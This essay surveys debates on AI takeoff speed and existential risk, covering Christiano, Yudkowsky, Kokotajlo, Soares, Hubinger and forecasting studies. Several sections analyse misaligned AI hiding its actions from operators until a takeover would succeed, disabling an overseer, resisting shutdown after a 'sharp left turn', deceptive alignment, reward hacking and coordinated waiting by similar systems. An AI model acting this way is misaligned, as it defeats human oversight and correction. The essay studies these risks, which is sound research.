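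To tell these positions apart, we need to know what he expected if takeoff was slow. He had already written in 2019 that he was scared even if there were several years. In the interview with Filan, he said his default picture of failure was that "the world will gradually drift off the rails". He compared people in that world to someone very rich on paper whose instructions never seem to have any effect, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

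Christiano also thought it reasonable to compare a misaligned AI system to a bad employee, but there might be ten such systems for every human, doing almost all the important work and running most of the armies that matter. He expected little resistance, but thought that if people did fight back, the result could be violent conflict instead of a gradual loss of human control. This scenario doesn't require one project to leap ahead of the others. He expected it to take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete.

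These remarks rule out the top row of the table. If his "default picture" was also the kind of failure he thought most likely, slow takeoff would account for more than half of the 15%, and the risk given slow takeoff would be above 11%. But calling something a default picture doesn't give it a probability, and he does not seem to have published separate figures for the two cases.

Some journalists seem to have made a different mistake, treating Christiano's account of one route to disaster as evidence that another was unlikely. According to a comment in a forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the wording of his original 2019 draft led them to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low.

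Differences between people's estimates look at first like better evidence that risk follows takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), by Scott Alexander, lists estimates from people worried about AI. It puts Christiano at 10–20% and Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, at over 90%. Others on the list include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%; MacAskill at 3%; the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50% on a somewhat related question. The average person working on alignment gives about 30%.

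Christiano and Yudkowsky must disagree about how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, as well as how likely it is, to account for the gap between their risk estimates. If Christiano agreed that a fast takeoff would carry a 90% risk, his one-third chance of a fast takeoff would contribute 30% on its own, which is more than his 22% for AI takeover of every kind. To be consistent with that 22%, he could put the risk from a fast takeoff at 66% at most, and only if he thought a slow one completely safe.

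### How other researchers divided the risk

Some researchers thought the risk depended heavily on a sudden jump in progress. In February 2018, when Christiano published his essay on takeoff, Katja Grace of AI Impacts was collecting arguments for sudden progress. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought this could happen "without a step change in anything", but that it seemed less likely than with one.

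Her remark could mean that a takeover is less likely if progress is gradual, or that a takeover combined with gradual progress is less likely overall than one combined with sudden progress. Both are true in the invented case above, where the risk of takeover is 16% given a continuous takeoff and 40% given a discontinuous one, and the two branches contribute 10.7 and 13.3 percentage points to the total risk. If the chance of a continuous takeoff rose to 80%, the branches would contribute 12.8 and 8 points, so only the first reading would hold. She did not claim on either reading that gradual progress makes a takeover improbable. She left the arguments for another time, and said she found none of the arguments for sudden progress she had collected so far very compelling.

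Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a larger group. In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. The scenarios were:

- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
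- influence-seeking systems, from Christiano's 2019 account
- systems that pursue easily measured goals, from the same account
- a war between humans that AI made possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
- anything else

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "anything else" it was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) Sudden takeover by a single system had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, but its median was no higher than those of the gradual ones. Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for sudden takeover since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that this might only mean respondents had raised their estimates for other scenarios, not that they had found a fast takeoff less plausible.

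Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the answers for the single-system scenario ranged from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives some of the survey's fuller results, which were not public. The median respondent put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual answers ran from 0.1% to 100%. All the respondents had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. It does show that the people most concerned about AI had not based their concern on a sudden jump.

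The survey can't show how dangerous respondents thought a gradual takeoff would be, because its question took a catastrophe as given and covered only how it had come about. For example, a respondent might put the total risk at 10%, and attribute a tenth of that to the single-system scenario and a fifth to Christiano's two scenarios together, or 1% and 2% in absolute terms. If the respondent associates the single-system scenario with a discontinuous takeoff and Christiano's scenarios with a continuous one, and gives a discontinuous takeoff a one-third chance, each type of takeoff carries a 3% risk from these scenarios. If they give a discontinuous takeoff only a 10% chance, the same answers imply a risk of 10% in a discontinuous takeoff and about 2% in a continuous one.

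### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why informed people reach such different estimates. In 2022 it ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Neither group persuaded the other much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

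The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap was probably not due to misunderstanding. The sample was small, though, and the concerned experts were referred by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

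The two groups agreed about one large part of the question. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet their final estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 150. The Forecasting Research Institute traced the gap to four other disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant domain
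- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

A forecast of AI capabilities leaves open questions about alignment and institutions. How hard it would be to kill everyone is a further question, since someone might expect AI systems to escape human control and still doubt that they could, or would, cause extinction.

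The sceptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid human extinction seem unlikely to them. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. This is probably the clearest case of people who expect a slower transition also giving a much lower risk estimate. But the sceptics were thinking of a transition that takes centuries, whereas Christiano, who also expected no sudden jump, thought the last stage would take one to five years.

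The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. This question differed from the one about 2100 in both time span and outcomes, so we can't tell how much each difference narrowed the gap. At least some of the sceptics' optimism about 2100 seems to have come from a belief that serious harm would happen later or take a milder form.

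The concerned group started from a different precedent. The arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals died out. The strength of this comparison depends much more on how capable AI eventually becomes than on whether it gets there suddenly.

The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One commenter on the summary argued that if such an argument fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. Another pointed out that the concerned group began its account by claiming that many things have to go right to *avoid* extinction, and that the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned position. Each side could therefore accuse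 the other of relying on a long chain of assumptions. The argument that gradual progress implies safety has the same weakness, since it assumes that failures will be visible, fixable and fixed in time.

The participants looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that might bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. AI's near-term economic effects did not look like a strong test for either group. A steady rise in output, the sign of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, therefore seems unlikely to settle the argument about risk.

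The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. This counts somewhat against the assumption that the world will change slowly, but it does not show whose estimate of the danger to trust. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the questions that resolve in 2030, which should show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views on long-term existential risk.

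## How fast, uneven and abrupt continuous progress can be

Barnett's definition of continuous takeoff limits how far one AI system can surpass the systems before it, but not how many systems arrive in a year or how unevenly the resulting power spreads. It also allows a system's behaviour to change abruptly when a small gain in ability makes a new course of action worthwhile.

### Three years of doubling

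Christiano estimated that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He based this largely on how quickly AI gets cheaper, telling Filan that the cost of having an AI system do a fixed task halved in roughly a year. In 2021 this hardly mattered to the economy, since running the neural networks for even a fleet of self-driving cars would cost little. But once AI systems can replace researchers and other workers, halving their cost is like doubling the workforce. Christiano expected bottlenecks to stop output from doubling each time, but he still expected very large effects within a few years.

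He was much less sure when this period would begin. He gave a 5–10% chance that AI would make most human work much faster within ten years, about 25% within 20 years and about 50% within 40. So a takeoff could be short even if it starts decades from now. He also thought one to five years was a relatively long estimate for takeoff among people who worked on alignment, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of a takeoff lasting only one month.

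*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar estimate by Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in terms of computing power. Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. The essay compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep.

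How much can change in three years depends on how quickly the relevant ability doubles:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | 380 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | about 33,000 times |

These curves are all continuous. But suppose researchers need six months to find and fix a fault in a new system. By the time they finish, the best system is 1.4 times as capable as the one they fixed if capability doubles every year, and 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every four months. Each system may be only slightly better than the last, while the latest one that people have had time to understand falls further behind the best.

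### What a lead is worth

Smooth progress can also leave one country or company far stronger than the rest, as the rifle example in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* shows. If two developers follow the same curve, the value of a lead depends on how steep the curve is:

| Time for capability to double | Value of a six-month lead | Lead needed for a fourfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 24 months |
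| 7 months | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 months |

These ratios don't show how large an advantage one side needs to overpower the other. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used military history to estimate this. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that in the industrial era, a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If events move 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage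 in this way.

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use public discoveries as well as its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if it invents less than everyone else combined. Investors might support it for several years while it sold little, and spies might not help its rivals catch up in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

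Kokotajlo imagined the lead shrinking to six months, which he said would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he considered sufficient.

One reader doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have fought for long in 1910, because the rest of the world could not have supplied enough fuel and steel for its army. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure came from large states. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can seize power. Cortés arrived in Mexico with a far smaller share of the region's resources than that and ruled it three years later.

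Christiano objected that a project which hoards its technology gives up income it could spend on developing more. He also thought somebody would usually have built a slightly weaker system already. If it is worth raising a sum of money to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world. By this reasoning, a lead of a year should be rare in a field where many rich companies compete. Wei Dai suggested that a project could get around the first objection by selling the use of its system without revealing how it works.

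Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project knows 100 ideas, its rival knows 90, and each gains 10 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Then progress speeds up to 100 ideas a year, mostly through public discoveries that both projects can use. Even if the leader's secrets now put it 20 ideas ahead, its rival needs only about ten weeks to cover that distance, compared with two years at the old pace. To still be a full year ahead, the leader would need a lead of 100 ideas, which is ten years of progress at the old pace.

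Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong." If the leading project produces only a small part of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if, for example, 30% of the strategically relevant research took place inside one corporation when the takeoff began. The corporation might gain control of its government through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

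To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. They differed mainly over whether a company could do the same. Continuous progress makes it less likely that a small, unknown team will suddenly dominate the world, but it is much less reassuring about a state that already has a large share of the world's computing power, money and weapons.

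### Smooth ability, abrupt behaviour

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky disputed that smooth technological progress implies smooth effects. He accepted that people can always find, in hindsight, some part of the process that was continuous. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. But the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, has very different effects on either side of 1. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

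Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might behave the same way. Below the threshold, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size and the process dies out, but just above it the improvements compound. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

He saw another threshold in the incentives of an AI system that wants something its operators would not allow. A system that can hide 95% of what it does will exist before one that can hide everything, though perhaps only two hours before. The earlier system does nothing suspicious because it doesn't want its operators to catch it, but the later one acts. So even though the ability to conceal rises smoothly, the operators never see a rebellion 95% as serious as the real one.

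Yudkowsky thought earlier signs might even reassure an AI's operators. He expected a weaker system that partly understood its situation to learn to avoid some of the behaviour its operators could recognise as bad. The operators would then be pleased that it knew what to avoid.

A small improvement in concealment can make a takeover plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a takeover requires 50 separate acts and fails if people detect any one of them. If the system hides each act with 95% reliability, independently of the others, the plan has an 8% chance of going unnoticed. At 99% reliability the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. A system that will act only if it is at least 90% sure of success would still behave perfectly at 99% reliability.

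Christiano replied that earlier systems could have done practically the same thing as the world-ending system. If one system can improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done so in a month several years earlier, so the explosion would have begun with the earlier system. He expected AI to double the overall speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

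He made an exception for a world in which people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research. If they later changed their minds, a sudden takeoff would be very likely, because the unused ability would have built up.

Yudkowsky objected that crucial technologies are often invented outside the areas that receive most of the investment. Many companies were investing in better software, but no other medium-sized team with comparable computing power was trying to build a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Christiano agreed that individual projects can improve suddenly when they discover a useful trick, but he thought jumps in the best available system were rarer because its developers have already found most of the easy improvements. In his view, AlphaGo showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the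 records, and a similar jump was much less likely in an industry that had already spent trillions on research.

Christiano's reply weakens the comparison with a nuclear reaction, but he didn't address the concealment example. If earlier systems could hide 95% of what they did, coming first would give them no reason to reveal themselves. His own 2019 account ends with a sudden breakdown for a similar reason. The two men disagreed more about how much AI would have changed the world beforehand than about whether systems might wait for a good opportunity.

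A reader raised the same difficulty for Barnett in the comments on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*. A misaligned system that cannot yet win has no reason to turn on people, so it may wait alongside the older systems that everyone relies on. Another reader added that such systems would mostly follow instructions, so each company would profit from using more of them and add only slightly to the danger. At some point the systems' combined power would be enough to take control. Barnett answered that failed attempts would come before the first successful one, and developers could learn from them. Early failures seem likely if some systems misjudge their chances or are too simple to plan ahead. But as systems get better at judging when they would succeed, they should make fewer failed attempts.

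### Why economic growth may come too late

Christiano's growth test uses world output because economic change is easy to measure and should accompany other large effects. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return may result from different AI capabilities, and after different delays. Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect them at the same time, and thought the point of no return would probably come first.

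One reason is that an AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be a valuable adviser to a political faction but couldn't replace many office workers. Companies also need time to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, while a war or a struggle for political power can end much sooner. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves. If a misaligned system could persuade those in power that the existing safeguards were adequate, it wouldn't have to conquer anyone at first.

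Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He admitted that the comparison was far from perfect, and reported that Christiano objected to it and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could use them months or years before much better versions existed.

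*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily yet have little effect on world output until shortly before it transformed the economy. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, works through a simple case in which total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 100, and AI output matches it in year 0.

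| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would be fast, because the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI output was only half of human output. A modest difference in a smooth growth rate can decide whether a takeoff is slow or fast by Christiano's definition. Even in the slow case, AI adds only a few percentage points to growth until about three years before its output matches human output.

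Christiano listed several complications. People and AI may produce more together than separately, which would bring the economic effects forward. Shortages of computers and other capital would also make takeoff slower. But developers might use much of their AI for AI research, which could speed up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy.

He had originally given a fast takeoff, by his own test, a 30% chance, and in this reply he raised that to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. His estimate of the chance of a true jump had continued to fall and was below 10%. The increase was therefore not a sign that he had come to agree with Yudkowsky.

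A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that evidence that AI will take a long time to affect the economy counts against a slow takeoff with large economic effects, but not against a slow takeoff without them. Such evidence therefore doesn't favour a sudden jump.

### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests in its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year.

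This looks continuous, with one change to a steeper slope and no sudden leap by a single project. But equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains in AI's ability to affect the world, and an average of many tests can hide jumps in particular skills. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The best of the leading models scored 0.5% at the time. The foundation measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day that it recorded the 63%, it also recorded 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. Much of what a model can do may therefore depend on the tools around it, which developers can change without training a new model.

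METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR issued a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent values by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

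METR's January table showed the horizon doubling about every six and a half months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The trend has been fairly smooth but has steepened. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its chart can't show whether growth has slowed or sped up beyond that point. A long horizon also doesn't mean a system is dependable, because by definition it fails half the tasks of that length.

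If a 16-hour horizon doubled every seven months for three years, it would reach about 565 hours, or 14 working weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 8,200 hours, or roughly four working years. Both paths are continuous, but they would give people very different amounts of time to prepare.

Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually before any catastrophe. Anthropic's figures support this so far, although the change has been quick. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. The figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so they are weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be.

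AI has so far had much less effect on the size of the world economy. Christiano thought the biggest question for his growth test was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year. Reuters had reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion.

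Revenue is only a rough measure of AI's contribution, but it shows how late the growth test might give a signal. If the combined revenue tripled every year from late 2026, it would approach $100 trillion in about six years. Under the simple model above, AI would add less than one percentage point to world growth in any year before late 2028. Over those two years, a 16-hour time horizon that doubled every four months would grow to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

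## Whether alignment can be solved on weaker systems first

AI can improve smoothly and still leave people only a few years to prepare. What they can achieve in that time depends largely on whether they can do the hard work of alignment on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Gradualists who think so are relying on three things:

- Weaker systems show the same failures that would be dangerous in stronger ones.
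- Methods that fix those failures in weaker systems also work on stronger ones.
- AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) explains that if AI ability grows continuously, some systems must fall between the harmless and the lethal. Some will be fairly general but poor at planning against people, and others will try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers could test a model repeatedly during training with tasks that tempt it to deceive. They would see the early, clumsy attempts, try out remedies, and slow down if the trend steepened. They would probably have more than one try at alignment, and might align a system about as capable as themselves and then use it to help align its successor.

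Kulveit added that "continuity does not imply safety", and each part of the gradualists' hope needs something more:

| Part of the hope | What continuity provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems show the same failures | Systems of intermediate strength | Whether a failure becomes visible before a system can hide it |
| Fixes carry over | A small step from each system to the next | Whether a fix depends on a weakness that later systems lose |
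| AI helps with the research | Assistants weaker than the systems people fear | Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous |

One critic of an early version of Kulveit's argument focused on the last row. Even if AI improves smoothly, it can become dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment research. Suppose AI can greatly speed up alignment research once it reaches 100 on some scale of ability, and can escape human control at 200. If ability doubles every year, researchers have a year of safe help, and if it doubles every four months, they have four months. If AI can instead escape control at 100 and greatly speed up the research only at 200, they have no period of safe help.

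Kulveit preferred to aim for a world in which no single AI system could ever kill everyone, because society's defences would grow along with AI. A reader replied that defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, nuclear deception and many other threats would all have to be ready in time. Some defences may be technically harder than the attacks, and people would have to obey laws and work with AI they didn't fully trust, while an out-of-control system would not.

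Kulveit also thought that most research plans rest on assumptions about continuity. One well-known proposal is for people to use an AI system to help train and oversee a slightly stronger one, then repeat. In a continuous world, problems would slow this process down, which would give developers a warning. If there is a discontinuity, the process fails without warning at some unknown step. He thought researchers had deep-seated intuitions about continuity that a single piece of evidence rarely changed. A plan can therefore look sound to one researcher and hopeless to another even when they agree on all the experiments so far.

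### When gradual takeoff makes alignment harder

In 2018 a commenter on Christiano's takeoff essay argued that a slow takeoff is in some ways worse for safety. Making an AI system safe probably reduces its capability. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned system only needs to be capable enough to stop anyone from building an unaligned one, and its strongest opponents are humans. In a sufficiently slow takeoff, it has to compete, despite its reduced capability, with other superintelligent systems, some of which are probably unaligned and already in use.

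Christiano agreed that neither slow nor fast takeoff is strictly easier to handle, because some plans work only in one of them. Studying failures in weaker systems takes time, so it works only if takeoff is slow. A plan in which one careful developer aligns the first powerful system and uses it to restrain everyone else works only if takeoff is fast, because that developer needs a long lead.

Christiano doubted that either sort of plan would work well in the real world, which is messier than either picture. He compared a collection of such plans to overfitting, the statistical mistake of fitting a model so closely to particular cases that it fails on new ones. He had more hope for a single plan that worked in several different simple situations.

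Another commenter suggested measuring the time available for alignment both in years and in doublings of the economy, and Christiano agreed that this was useful. If AI does most of the alignment research, the last year of a takeoff may contain far more research than the first. But if the work has to wait for human judgement, the faster economy doesn't help.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI gave one of the best-known reasons to think that fixes found on weaker systems will not carry over to stronger ones. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system starts to perform well far outside the situations it met in training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expected its alignment to be too shallow to extend to these new situations.

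His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, which led to appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the appetites and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares thought abilities generalise better than goals because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well. Those lessons are useful in almost any setting and for almost any goal. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the particular goal its developers intended.

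He imagined a company that trains a system in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, let its operators remove it from a game, and avoid needless damage to its surroundings. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Once the system's abilities generalise, it can infer that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals, and it stops accepting shutdown despite its training.

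Soares considered alignment a fairly normal scientific problem rather than an extraordinarily difficult one, but he thought almost nobody was working on its hardest parts. He expected weaker systems to keep improving on measures of alignment, which would create a false sense of security. This makes his prediction hard to test early, and he admitted that people who doubted it would probably keep doubting it until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance.

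Soares pictured goals generalising worse than abilities during a leap in capability, like the one that took humans so far beyond other animals. The same could happen if capability grew smoothly. If alignment weakened a little with each generation, researchers could watch the problem develop and work on it, as gradualists hope. It would be more dangerous if alignment appeared to hold for many generations and then failed abruptly, as in Yudkowsky's concealment example.

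*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### One flaw in many systems

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the speed and continuity of takeoff matter less than several other features, including how similar the deployed systems are. He expected them to be very similar. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors who did train their own would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Developers would also use the first advanced systems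 to help build later ones, so the later ones would inherit the same strengths and flaws.

If Hubinger was right, most systems would be about equally aligned or misaligned. Similar misaligned systems might cooperate easily and could all wait for the same opportunity, so deployed systems might give no warning shot. The alignment of the first advanced system would then be critical even in a continuous takeoff.

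Copies of the same AI system are less likely than independent systems to produce an isolated failure from which everyone can learn. Suppose ten companies each use an AI system with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws arise independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one system is flawed, but practically no chance that all ten are. If the systems are copies, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed and a 10% chance that all ten are.

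A reader thought developers would use similar algorithms but adapt their systems to different tasks, and that alignment would depend heavily on this adaptation. He added that humans are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even if AI systems were similar, he argued, early ones might be too incompetent to hide their deception, or researchers might demonstrate deception in a laboratory. Hubinger accepted that similarity would not make laboratory discoveries much less likely, but he thought studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory was different from having Chernobyl as an example.

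Similarity between systems could also support the gradualists' argument, since a fix that works on one system is more likely to work on all its copies. When many systems share a fix, its quality matters more, and so does researchers' ability to test it properly before everyone relies on it.

### The gradualist replies

In a written discussion in December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, disagreed about how much researchers could learn in advance. Alfour expected qualitative changes in how AI systems represent knowledge, especially once they left the laboratory and worked with outside tools. He thought methods developed earlier would then stop working.

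Christiano was more optimistic. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, before it became dangerous. They could also measure whether their remedies worked. He gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, if that problem emerged.

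He suggested looking for methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when failure becomes catastrophic. For example, if a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can test on harmless models whether they can gain that understanding. This gives researchers a way to choose methods that are less vulnerable to a sharp left turn, though it doesn't refute Soares.

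Christiano's scheme for supervision is an attempt at such a method, in which one AI system proposes plans and another helps people evaluate them. Alfour asked how the evaluator would keep up with the planner in situations unlike those in training. Christiano answered that both would be parts of the same model and receive the same data, so whatever helped the planner handle those situations should help the evaluator too. His research dealt with cases where this fails because the planner has information about a plan's consequences that the evaluator does not use.

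He also proposed a laboratory demonstration of the abrupt change that worried Yudkowsky. Researchers would observe increasingly capable systems under an overseer that only a sufficiently capable system could disable. If the weaker systems behaved well and a stronger one then disabled the overseer, with no failed attempts in between, people would have seen the danger under controlled conditions.

Christiano listed several ways this hope could fail. People might see the danger clearly but not know how to fix it, and gain only a short delay. Deployed systems might become deceptive without any similar warning in the laboratory. A method that relies on human evaluators might work well until AI surpassed them. He also broadly agreed with Alfour that the main technical methods would not help if well-behaved systems and their tools together formed a larger system that nobody had aligned.

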